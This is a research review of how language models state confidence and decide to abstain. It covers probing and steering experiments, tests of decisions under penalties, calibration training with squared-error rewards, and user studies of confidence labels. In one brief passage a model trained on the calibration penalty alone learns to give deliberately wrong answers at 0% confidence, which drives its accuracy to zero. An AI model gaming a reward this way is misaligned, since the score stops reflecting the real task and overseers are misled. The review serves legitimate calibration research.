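Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations, the numbers inside the model, just after it answered and before any mention of abstaining. A probe trained on them predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, and a second probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.66 whether the answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. The wording of the question therefore can't explain most of the result. In the study of clinical evidence grades, by contrast, a probe mainly detected wording.

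To test for cause and effect, Kumaran took the average difference in activations between Gemma 4's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers and removed the part shared with token probabilities. Kumaran then added or subtracted the rest while the model was choosing whether to commit to an answer or withdraw it. Shifting the activations toward low ratings made the model withdraw more answers, while shifting them toward high ratings made it withdraw only slightly fewer, perhaps because it withdrew only about 15% without any shift. So something tied to the ratings but not to token probabilities can change the decision. Kumaran thinks the rating and the decision both draw on one internal state, not that the printed rating causes the decision. The experiment covers only one model because the directions for ratings and token probabilities were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

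A related experiment had a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) shifted Gemma 3's activations along a direction based on its token probabilities. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without any change, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

### Decisions under penalties

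These results suggest that models use something like confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, seem to find the opposite. They told models that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points, with λ as high as 100. If a model's chance of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, which is more than 0 only when c is above λ ÷ (1 + λ):

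| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is reasonable because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

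The team then ignored the models' decisions and applied the formula to their stated confidence. The table gives average scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled so they can be compared across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the formula |
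|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores on this test only weakly support this. All ten models still scored below zero with the formula, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. GPT-5 nano gained the most, probably because its low confidence led the formula to reject nearly everything. The models' confidence was very poorly calibrated on these questions, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85.

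The two sets of findings are compatible because Kumaran's AUROCs depend on which answers a model withdraws, while the scores under penalties depend mostly on how many it withdraws. If a model withdraws only its five lowest-rated answers out of 500, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it will score badly if the penalty calls for withdrawing 400. Kumaran's prompt also presented the decision on its own and warned the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

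### Wording and stakes

How often a model abstains depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. When its confidence (based on token probabilities) was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although it should always have answered. The same prompt produced almost no abstention in Gemma 3 until the threshold reached 80%. The team then generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention.

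Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and abstaining earned points equal to the threshold, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

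With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it didn't rise without the line either. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly).

One of Moon's results fits poorly with Kumaran's. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Most of their confidence ratings were close to the maximum, so there was little variation to detect, but the link between ratings and decisions may also be weaker in small models.

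Larger models may respond more to stakes. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by always abstaining. *I-CALM* found that GPT-5 mini's willingness to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for a mistake. So a reader can't assume that a model applies a stricter standard for "high" to a question about a drug dose than to one about film trivia, even though a mistake about the dose would be more serious.

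### Where the rating forms

A model might work out its confidence rating only when asked for it, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They relied on the fact that a model processes text in order, so each position can draw only on what came before. At the line break right after the answer, the model has not yet reached the request for a rating.

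Changing the activations at that line break changed the later rating. When the team copied the activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The same changes at the next position had little or no effect. The effects at the line break also appeared in earlier layers than those at the position where the model prints the rating, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to that position.

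Another test blocked connections between positions. Blocking the printing position's direct access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking its access to the line break changed the rating in about 21%. This second effect appeared only with a very short prompt, probably because a longer one gives the information other routes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues therefore describe retrieval of a stored estimate as the main process in these models, but not necessarily the only one.

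The stored estimate contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The team suggests that the rating reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, the rating was slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers (an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75).

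### Exploring alternatives before rating

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, conclude nearly the opposite, that a model has no stored confidence to report and must first explore possible answers. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, this rose to 0.80. Accuracy rose too, from 41% to 63%, so the ratings in the two conditions covered different sets of right and wrong answers. The factual questions are a cleaner test, because reasoning hardly affected accuracy on them:

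| Reasoning on factual questions | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.66 |
| About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |

For comparison, the team had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning and measured how much the answers varied. On the factual questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar amount of generated text. Podolak and Verma argue that both methods work by revealing alternative answers. If a model produces Cambridge and then London as possible birthplaces for Charles Babbage, the disagreement is grounds for a lower rating.

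They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, read DeepSeek's reasoning and estimate how likely each possible final answer was. With the longest reasoning, the uncertainty in these estimates identified wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.84, compared with 0.85), so an outside reader can get a similarly useful signal from the text alone. But the correlation between the two signals was only 0.57, so DeepSeek's rating may contain information that isn't in the text.

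The two studies suggest that a model forms a rough estimate of its confidence along with its answer, and that reasoning can improve this estimate. DeepSeek's ratings of factual answers were somewhat informative even without reasoning, and so were Gemma's, so the claim that there is no stored confidence is too strong. In a reasoning model that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested, information about confidence was spread throughout the reasoning text, which fits this account. The benefit of reasoning may depend on the task, since longer reasoning sometimes led a model to overrate climate statements.

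### Certainty as the default

The format of a rating can also change how often a model admits uncertainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If it is in neither the red nor the white box, it must be in the blue one. If the story rules out only the white box, it might be in the blue one. The team used 300 stories with uncertain answers and counted how often the model expressed certainty anyway:

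| Format | What counted as uncertain | False certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A hedge such as "might" or "could" | 14% |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The model nearly always gave a 5, even when the story left the answer open. A "high", "medium" or "low" rating is more like this score than like free wording, so it might have the same problem, but the team did not test one.

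Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The numerical prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question, without first asking it to choose yes or no. A 5 could therefore have meant that the model was certain the story didn't answer the question. The abstention prompt avoided this ambiguity by telling the model when to reply "I don't know".

The team looked inside the model for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can identify and adjust separately. Certainty seemed to be the default, while uncertainty depended on a small group of dedicated features. Suppressing 20 of these removed correct hedges entirely, but suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect on certain answers. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected up to 32 of 34 false certainties in words and 30 of 82 in the abstention format,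 but only 1 of 241 in numerical scores. Even a strong internal push toward uncertainty rarely lowered the score, so the numerical format did more than make the same uncertainty harder to see. The experiment used one small model with reasoning switched off, and larger models or longer reasoning might reduce the problem.

### Whether hedges match a model's own uncertainty

Some researchers ask whether a model's wording is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers have the model answer the same question repeatedly and measure how often the new answers contradict the original. They then estimate how certain the original sounds to readers and compare the two:

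faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the wording sounds − internal confidence|

If a model writes that someone was "probably" born in 1961, readers might take that as 70% certain. If nine out of ten repeated answers are consistent with 1961, the model's internal confidence is 90%. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between the two, or 0.8. Researchers average these scores so that every confidence level from 0 to 1 counts equally, which keeps the most common levels from dominating.

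The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this average, which is only a modest improvement on the 0.5 that a model would score by never hedging. The measure can also reward uninformative hedging, since a model that attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to every claim would score 0.75. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to individual steps of a model's reasoning, and averages only over the range of confidence that the model uses.

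A model could also use a hedge consistently but differently from people. Liu and Cohan allowed for this by giving each phrase a value based on the model's internal confidence. For GPT-5, these values were off by an average of 0.11 on new answers from the same dataset and 0.26 on answers from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

However, the values of different phrases were close together, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the values within a dataset was only 8% of their mean. Larger models generally used each phrase more consistently but distinguished less between phrases. Prompting a model to draw on its own sense of uncertainty did not help it distinguish between them. With this prompting, the spread for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

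Developers could instead add hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewords an answer to match a separate estimate of its uncertainty. The most reliable estimate came from repeated answers, which take a lot of compute to generate. The new hedges can only be as good as that estimate, so if a model makes the same mistake every time, the rewritten answer will still sound certain.

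## Training experiments that try to make ratings accurate

Developers can train a model to state more accurate ratings instead of adding hedges afterwards. Most recent methods penalise the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is the Brier score for a single answer.

### Why a squared penalty favours honesty

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so on average:

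expected penalty = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the one before it is zero only when c = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, those averages would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the model would lower its penalty by exaggerating.

The same rule works for labels once the developer gives them values. If low counts as 0.3, medium as 0.6 and high as 0.9, the expected penalties are:

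| Chance of being right | Low | Medium | High | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.49 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | Medium |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.17 | High |

The best label is the one whose value is closest to p, so the boundaries lie halfway between the values, at 0.45 and 0.75. This gives "high" a fixed meaning, a chance above 75%, and a tester can check whether at least 75% of "high" answers are right. If every "high" answer had a 78% chance of being right, the model would be following the rule, although its accuracy on those answers would be 12 points below the label's value of 90%.

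### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this penalty to the confidence figure that a model prints. Before printing a figure, the model assigns a probability to each one it could print. ConfTuner multiplies each figure's squared error by the probability of printing it, adds the results, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. Suppose an answer is wrong, and the model had a 60% chance of printing "90%" and a 40% chance of printing "20%". The total is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.50, and moving probability toward "20%" would lower it.

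The team trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It then tested them on HotpotQA and on four other sets, covering mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows the results before and after training:

| Model | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: other sets | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
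| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Every average improved, but the benefit depended partly on the subject of the training questions. When the team trained the Llama model on mathematics instead, its ECE fell to 0.08 on mathematics but was 0.23 on HotpotQA, rather than 0.04. Training also lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, usually by 3 percentage points or less, though Ministral lost 5.7 points on the implicit reasoning questions.

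Li and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of high, medium and low labels. They trained the models to give numerical ratings, then asked for labels, defining high as 66% to 100%, medium as 33% to 66% and low as anything less. Averaged over the five sets, the labels had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57 before training, barely better than guessing, and 0.63 to 0.66 after it. The trained models' numerical ratings did slightly better, at 0.67 to 0.69. What the models learned about numbers therefore mostly carried over to labels.

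### Calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

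Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, p, the expected reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.36 and one with a 30% chance averages 0.09, so the model does best by giving the answer it judges most likely to be right.

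Without the first term, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When the team trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The team then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

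| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it elsewhere. When training rewarded only correctness, the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues got similar results with OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, although Qwen3's ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23.

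The averages for the other sets combine overconfidence on some sets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, the trained model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. Training reduced the hard-easy effect but did not remove it.

A version trained on mathematics lost more accuracy. The team first showed the model 500 examples, written by DeepSeek-R1, of how to discuss its own uncertainty. On other subjects, this lowered its ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered its accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from how the model filled in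 the answer field. A developer who checked only calibration would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### Models that start with near-constant confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings a model produces, and many small models produce almost no low ones. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of at least 95%, and two models never gave a confidence below 50%. All seven failed a validity test, adapted from clinical psychology, that rejects nearly constant ratings. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so the few lower ratings carried some information.

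Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases like Kumaran's, and five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. This result is weak evidence about verbal scales because the printed prompt instructed the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer, so many probably replied with only a rating.

Wang and colleagues examined how this habit limits training in a September 2026 paper on what they call confidence priors. Three newer models, including Qwen3 8B, stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. The team used groups of eight attempts at each question. If a model gives a low rating in 1% of its attempts, about 92% of such groups will contain no low rating, so there is seldom one to reward. The team proves more generally that the rarer a rating is, the less each round of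 training can change its probability.

After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3 8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. Its AUROC did not rise on the training questions, but it rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight mathematics test sets. The team concludes from the training result that the model had only moved between a few high confidence figures, which is too strong given the test results. The difference may arise because training used only questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, while on ordinary tests a model can raise its AUROC by telling easy questions from hard ones.

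To widen the range of ratings, Wang and colleagues added a stage before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the share of correct answers and that response's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers were right, a correct response got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then chose roughly equal numbers of examples for every target from 0.01 to 1.00 and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning from correct responses only.

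The table gives averages for Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics questions, the subject of the training, and eight sets on other subjects:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Calibration reward | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
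| Added stage, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The extra stage improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement learning methods the team tried, without lowering average accuracy. It also helped a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. But using the extra stage alone lowered Qwen3's AUROC outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61, so Qwen3 needed both stages.

The team repeated the full procedure with low, medium and high labels instead of percentages. The AUROC was 0.80 on mathematics and 0.68 on other subjects, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 for percentages. The three labels kept most of the information in the percentages but lost some of it, even though the model was trained to use them.

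The ECEs are harder to compare because the team counted "high" as 0.75. This makes a mistaken "high" look less overconfident than a mistaken 95%, which partly explains why, without the extra stage, labels had an ECE of 0.24 outside mathematics while percentages had more than 0.30. It also raises the labels' ECE on easy questions. The model was right about 95% of the time on one set of school mathematics problems, so even if it had labelled every answer "high", its ECE would have been about 0.20.

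### A failed attempt and a later rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to correct near-constant confidence ratings in Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model put 97.7% of its ratings at the top of the scale, and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe of its activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, so the model contained information about correctness that its ratings did not convey.

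The preregistered plan was to have the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then train it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. Ten correct answers gave a target of 95%, and none gave 5%. These targets depend on an answer key, although Cacioli calls the method teaching the model its own consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would be perfectly consistent but have a target of 5%.

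The plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of these had high targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating about 95%. Its AUROC on new questions fell to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules called for the project to stop.

Cacioli then restored the 893 missing questions and retrained the model, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control experiment with the same answers but randomly shuffled targets, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format.

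The rescued model stated either 5% or 95% confidence for nearly every answer. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so the figures are badly calibrated as literal probabilities but would work reasonably well as "low" and "high" labels. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The version trained only on correct answers lost just as much, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

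On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently jumped from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to explain by training on trivia and confidence targets. The two versions wrote their answers in different formats, and Cacioli used different programs to read them. The result also comes from one model and one training run. But the study's main lesson, that a model needs examples of low confidence to learn to express it, is consistent with Wang and colleagues' study, where balanced examples helped.

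### Whether training can target the evidence

All these methods reward stated confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. NOVA's fine-tuning on retrieved passages did the same, as does *RL-ARC* (2026), which still subtracts a squared penalty from a reward for the right answer. A model that can reliably answer a question from memory therefore does best by stating high confidence whatever it has read, so even a well-trained "high" may not reflect the strength of the sources.

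Evidence can affect these ratings indirectly, when missing information makes mistakes more likely. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the supporting paragraphs from two-thirds of their training questions. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas from eight paragraphs that didn't state it. The model wrote that direct information was missing, inferred "French" from his films, and stated 40% confidence. A model that had already learned his nationality would have received a higher reward for stating high confidence, even though the paragraphs supported the answer no better.

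In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) came closest to training a model's ratings to reflect the evidence. They trained models on several versions of the same question, each with different evidence. One version of a medical case might include only the patient's history, while another might add an examination, scans and laboratory tests. They measured how often the model answered each version correctly and trained its confidence to match that rate.

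A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't track the evidence. If it is right 90% of the time when questions come with all the evidence and 10% of the time when they come with none, and the two versions are equally common, it could state 50% confidence for both and still be perfectly calibrated. The team's training penalises this because each version has its own target.

The researchers tested three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6 on two sets of medical cases and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. On MuSiQue, the largest Qwen model's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.83. A score for how closely its confidence followed changes in its success rate rose from 0.27 to 0.72, but this score improved much less on the medical cases.

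The target is still correctness. The paper counts evidence as sufficient if a particular model can answer correctly using that evidence and its own knowledge, so the same documents can be sufficient for one model and not for another. The confidence comes from the probability that the model will answer instead of asking for more information, not from a rating that a user would see.

Other projects train models to use evidence better without training them to rate it. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards answers that agree with the retrieved text. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning were better than untrained ones at answering only when they had good evidence. *Double-Calibration* (2026) is a partial exception. It trains a small helper model to supply facts from a structured database, along with a calibrated confidence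 in them. This differs from judging whether a web page is trustworthy or supports a particular sentence.

No published method appears to train high, medium and low labels to track source quality or retrieval support. The squared penalty could be used for this because it works for any yes-or-no outcome. If a developer replaced "the answer is correct" with "the passage supports the answer", the model would get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability of support. Ma and colleagues' annotators judged 93,322 sentences separately for support and truth, and those judgments could be used to train a model to print a label for each.

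## How readers understand the labels

Even an accurate rating can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. If a developer trained a model to write "high" whenever a passage supports its answer, a user who thinks "high" means "probably true" would trust an answer copied faithfully from a hoax page. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret such ratings through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. All the participants lived in the United States and used AI chatbots at least once a month. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

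### What users take confidence to mean

In March 2025, the team interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about the side effects of a medicine. Some mock-ups had "high" or "low" confidence labels under the answers, and others had percentages. Everyone wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in at least four ways:

- the chance that the answer is correct
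- the share of the answer that is correct
- how closely the answer follows the source it cites
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Most benchmark tests measure the chance that an answer is correct, while how closely an answer follows its source is a form of retrieval support. A "high" rating doesn't guarantee that the model has checked anything, but one interviewee assumed that a very confident chatbot had verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched from one meaning to another during the same interview.

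Readers can easily confuse the chance that a whole answer is right with the share of statements that are right, but the two can differ widely. Suppose an answer contains ten statements, errors are independent, and the chatbot adds "85% confident". If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, each statement is about 98% likely to be right. If it means that 85% of such statements are right, the whole answer has only about a 20% chance of being free of mistakes (0.85 to the tenth power).

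The mock-ups may have caused some of the confusion. One described the rating in a pop-up as depending on the quality of the sources, and another used the words "reliable sources agree" to express high confidence. Eight young people are also too few to show how common each meaning is, and the team didn't ask about this in its survey.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because they seemed more exact, especially for medical questions. Others objected that a percentage is vague too if nobody explains how the system calculated it. They could accept a right answer marked "low", but considered a wrong answer marked "high" a serious failure. One person said they would probably stop using AI after seeing one.

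The May 2025 survey asked 1,000 adults when it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident. For health questions, 79% said it would be important, compared with 77% for legal questions and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they reported checking answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. People may not know they can ask for a rating, or may not trust one, and the survey results can't show which explanation is right.

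### How labels change opinions of an answer

For the experiment, in June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single question and answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start the drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Each person also saw one of six displays:

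| Display | What appeared with the answer |
|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" confidence in small text, with a "Learn more" link |
| Confidence bubble | The same rating in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Source label | Icons of sources |
| Sources and wording | Icons of sources, with a phrase or sentence that expressed high or low confidence |

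The team assigned high and low ratings regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measures how people react to ratings but not how much accurate ratings would help them.

People rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence rating, answers marked high averaged 3.77 and answers marked low averaged 3.62. Correct and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an uninformative rating affected people's opinions about as much as whether the answer was correct. Even answers marked low scored above 3, the middle of the scale, so people didn't take "low confidence" to mean "wrong".

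Across the whole experiment, the difference in perceived accuracy between correct and wrong answers corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.55, if the ratings follow a bell curve. Most people could barely tell which answers were right, so an informative label could have helped them a lot.

Before they learned whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot most when it showed the plain confidence label and second most when it showed source icons. They trusted it significantly less when it showed percentages, although the interviewees had mostly preferred them. The type of display explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. None of the five indicators significantly changed trust or perceived accuracy compared with showing no indicator.

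The average for each display understates the effect of the ratings because it combines people who saw a high rating with people who saw a low one. Averaging also gave the source icons an advantage over the confidence displays, since the icons had no "low" version.

The next screen showed whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of display made no detectable difference to trust, and correctness explained nearly half of the variation. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong.

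Trust fell more after high ratings than after low ones, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues emphasise that people lost more trust after a wrong answer marked high than after a right answer marked low, and suggest that chatbots should err towards caution. But that comparison mostly reflects whether the answer was right, not how it was rated. The effect of the rating depended on whether the answer was right, but this explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed.

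A larger fall in trust also doesn't mean that people end up with less of it. High ratings had made a better first impression, so some of the fall may have only cancelled that advantage. The results would show lasting damage only if trust ended up lower after a wrong answer marked high than after the same answer marked low. Repeated mistakes might matter more, but each person saw only one answer.

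### Whether people still check

Ratings could also affect what people do, which the screenshot experiment did not measure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer prepared by GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before giving their own answers.

One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the first group did. The single score and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

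The diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and follow fewer links to check answers themselves. Perhaps people who see a detailed account of where a model is uncertain assume that someone has already checked the answer, as the interviewee assumed about high confidence. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other two used scores that the model generated as text. A diagram also takes more effort to read than a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the comparison as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. But with these differences, the effects could come from the design of a display or the quality of its scores.

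### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Readers of intelligence reports have a harder task because they must interpret a likelihood term and a confidence level together. Suppose a report calls an event "likely", which officially means 55% to 80% in the United States. If confidence describes only how well supported that judgment is, low confidence should widen the range, perhaps to between 40% and 95%, without moving its centre. A reader who confuses confidence with likelihood might instead move the range down, to between 40% and 65%.

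Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that readers confuse confidence with probability. In two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, the confidence terms affected where people placed their estimates more than how wide they made their ranges. The first experiment included 41 intelligence analysts, who made the same mistake even though they work with these terms.

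About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others also gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked for a best estimate and its upper and lower limits at different points in the experiment. There were only 41 analysts, so the difference between the groups is clearer than the exact rate among analysts.

It is sometimes reasonable for a reader to adjust an estimate because the analyst has low confidence in it. If the reader has good grounds to think an event is unlikely, and an analyst calls it "likely" on thin evidence, the reader should give the analyst's view less weight. But the result is the reader's own estimate, and it is a mistake to treat it as what the analyst meant. If the analyst had already allowed for the thin evidence, the reader would be discounting for it twice.

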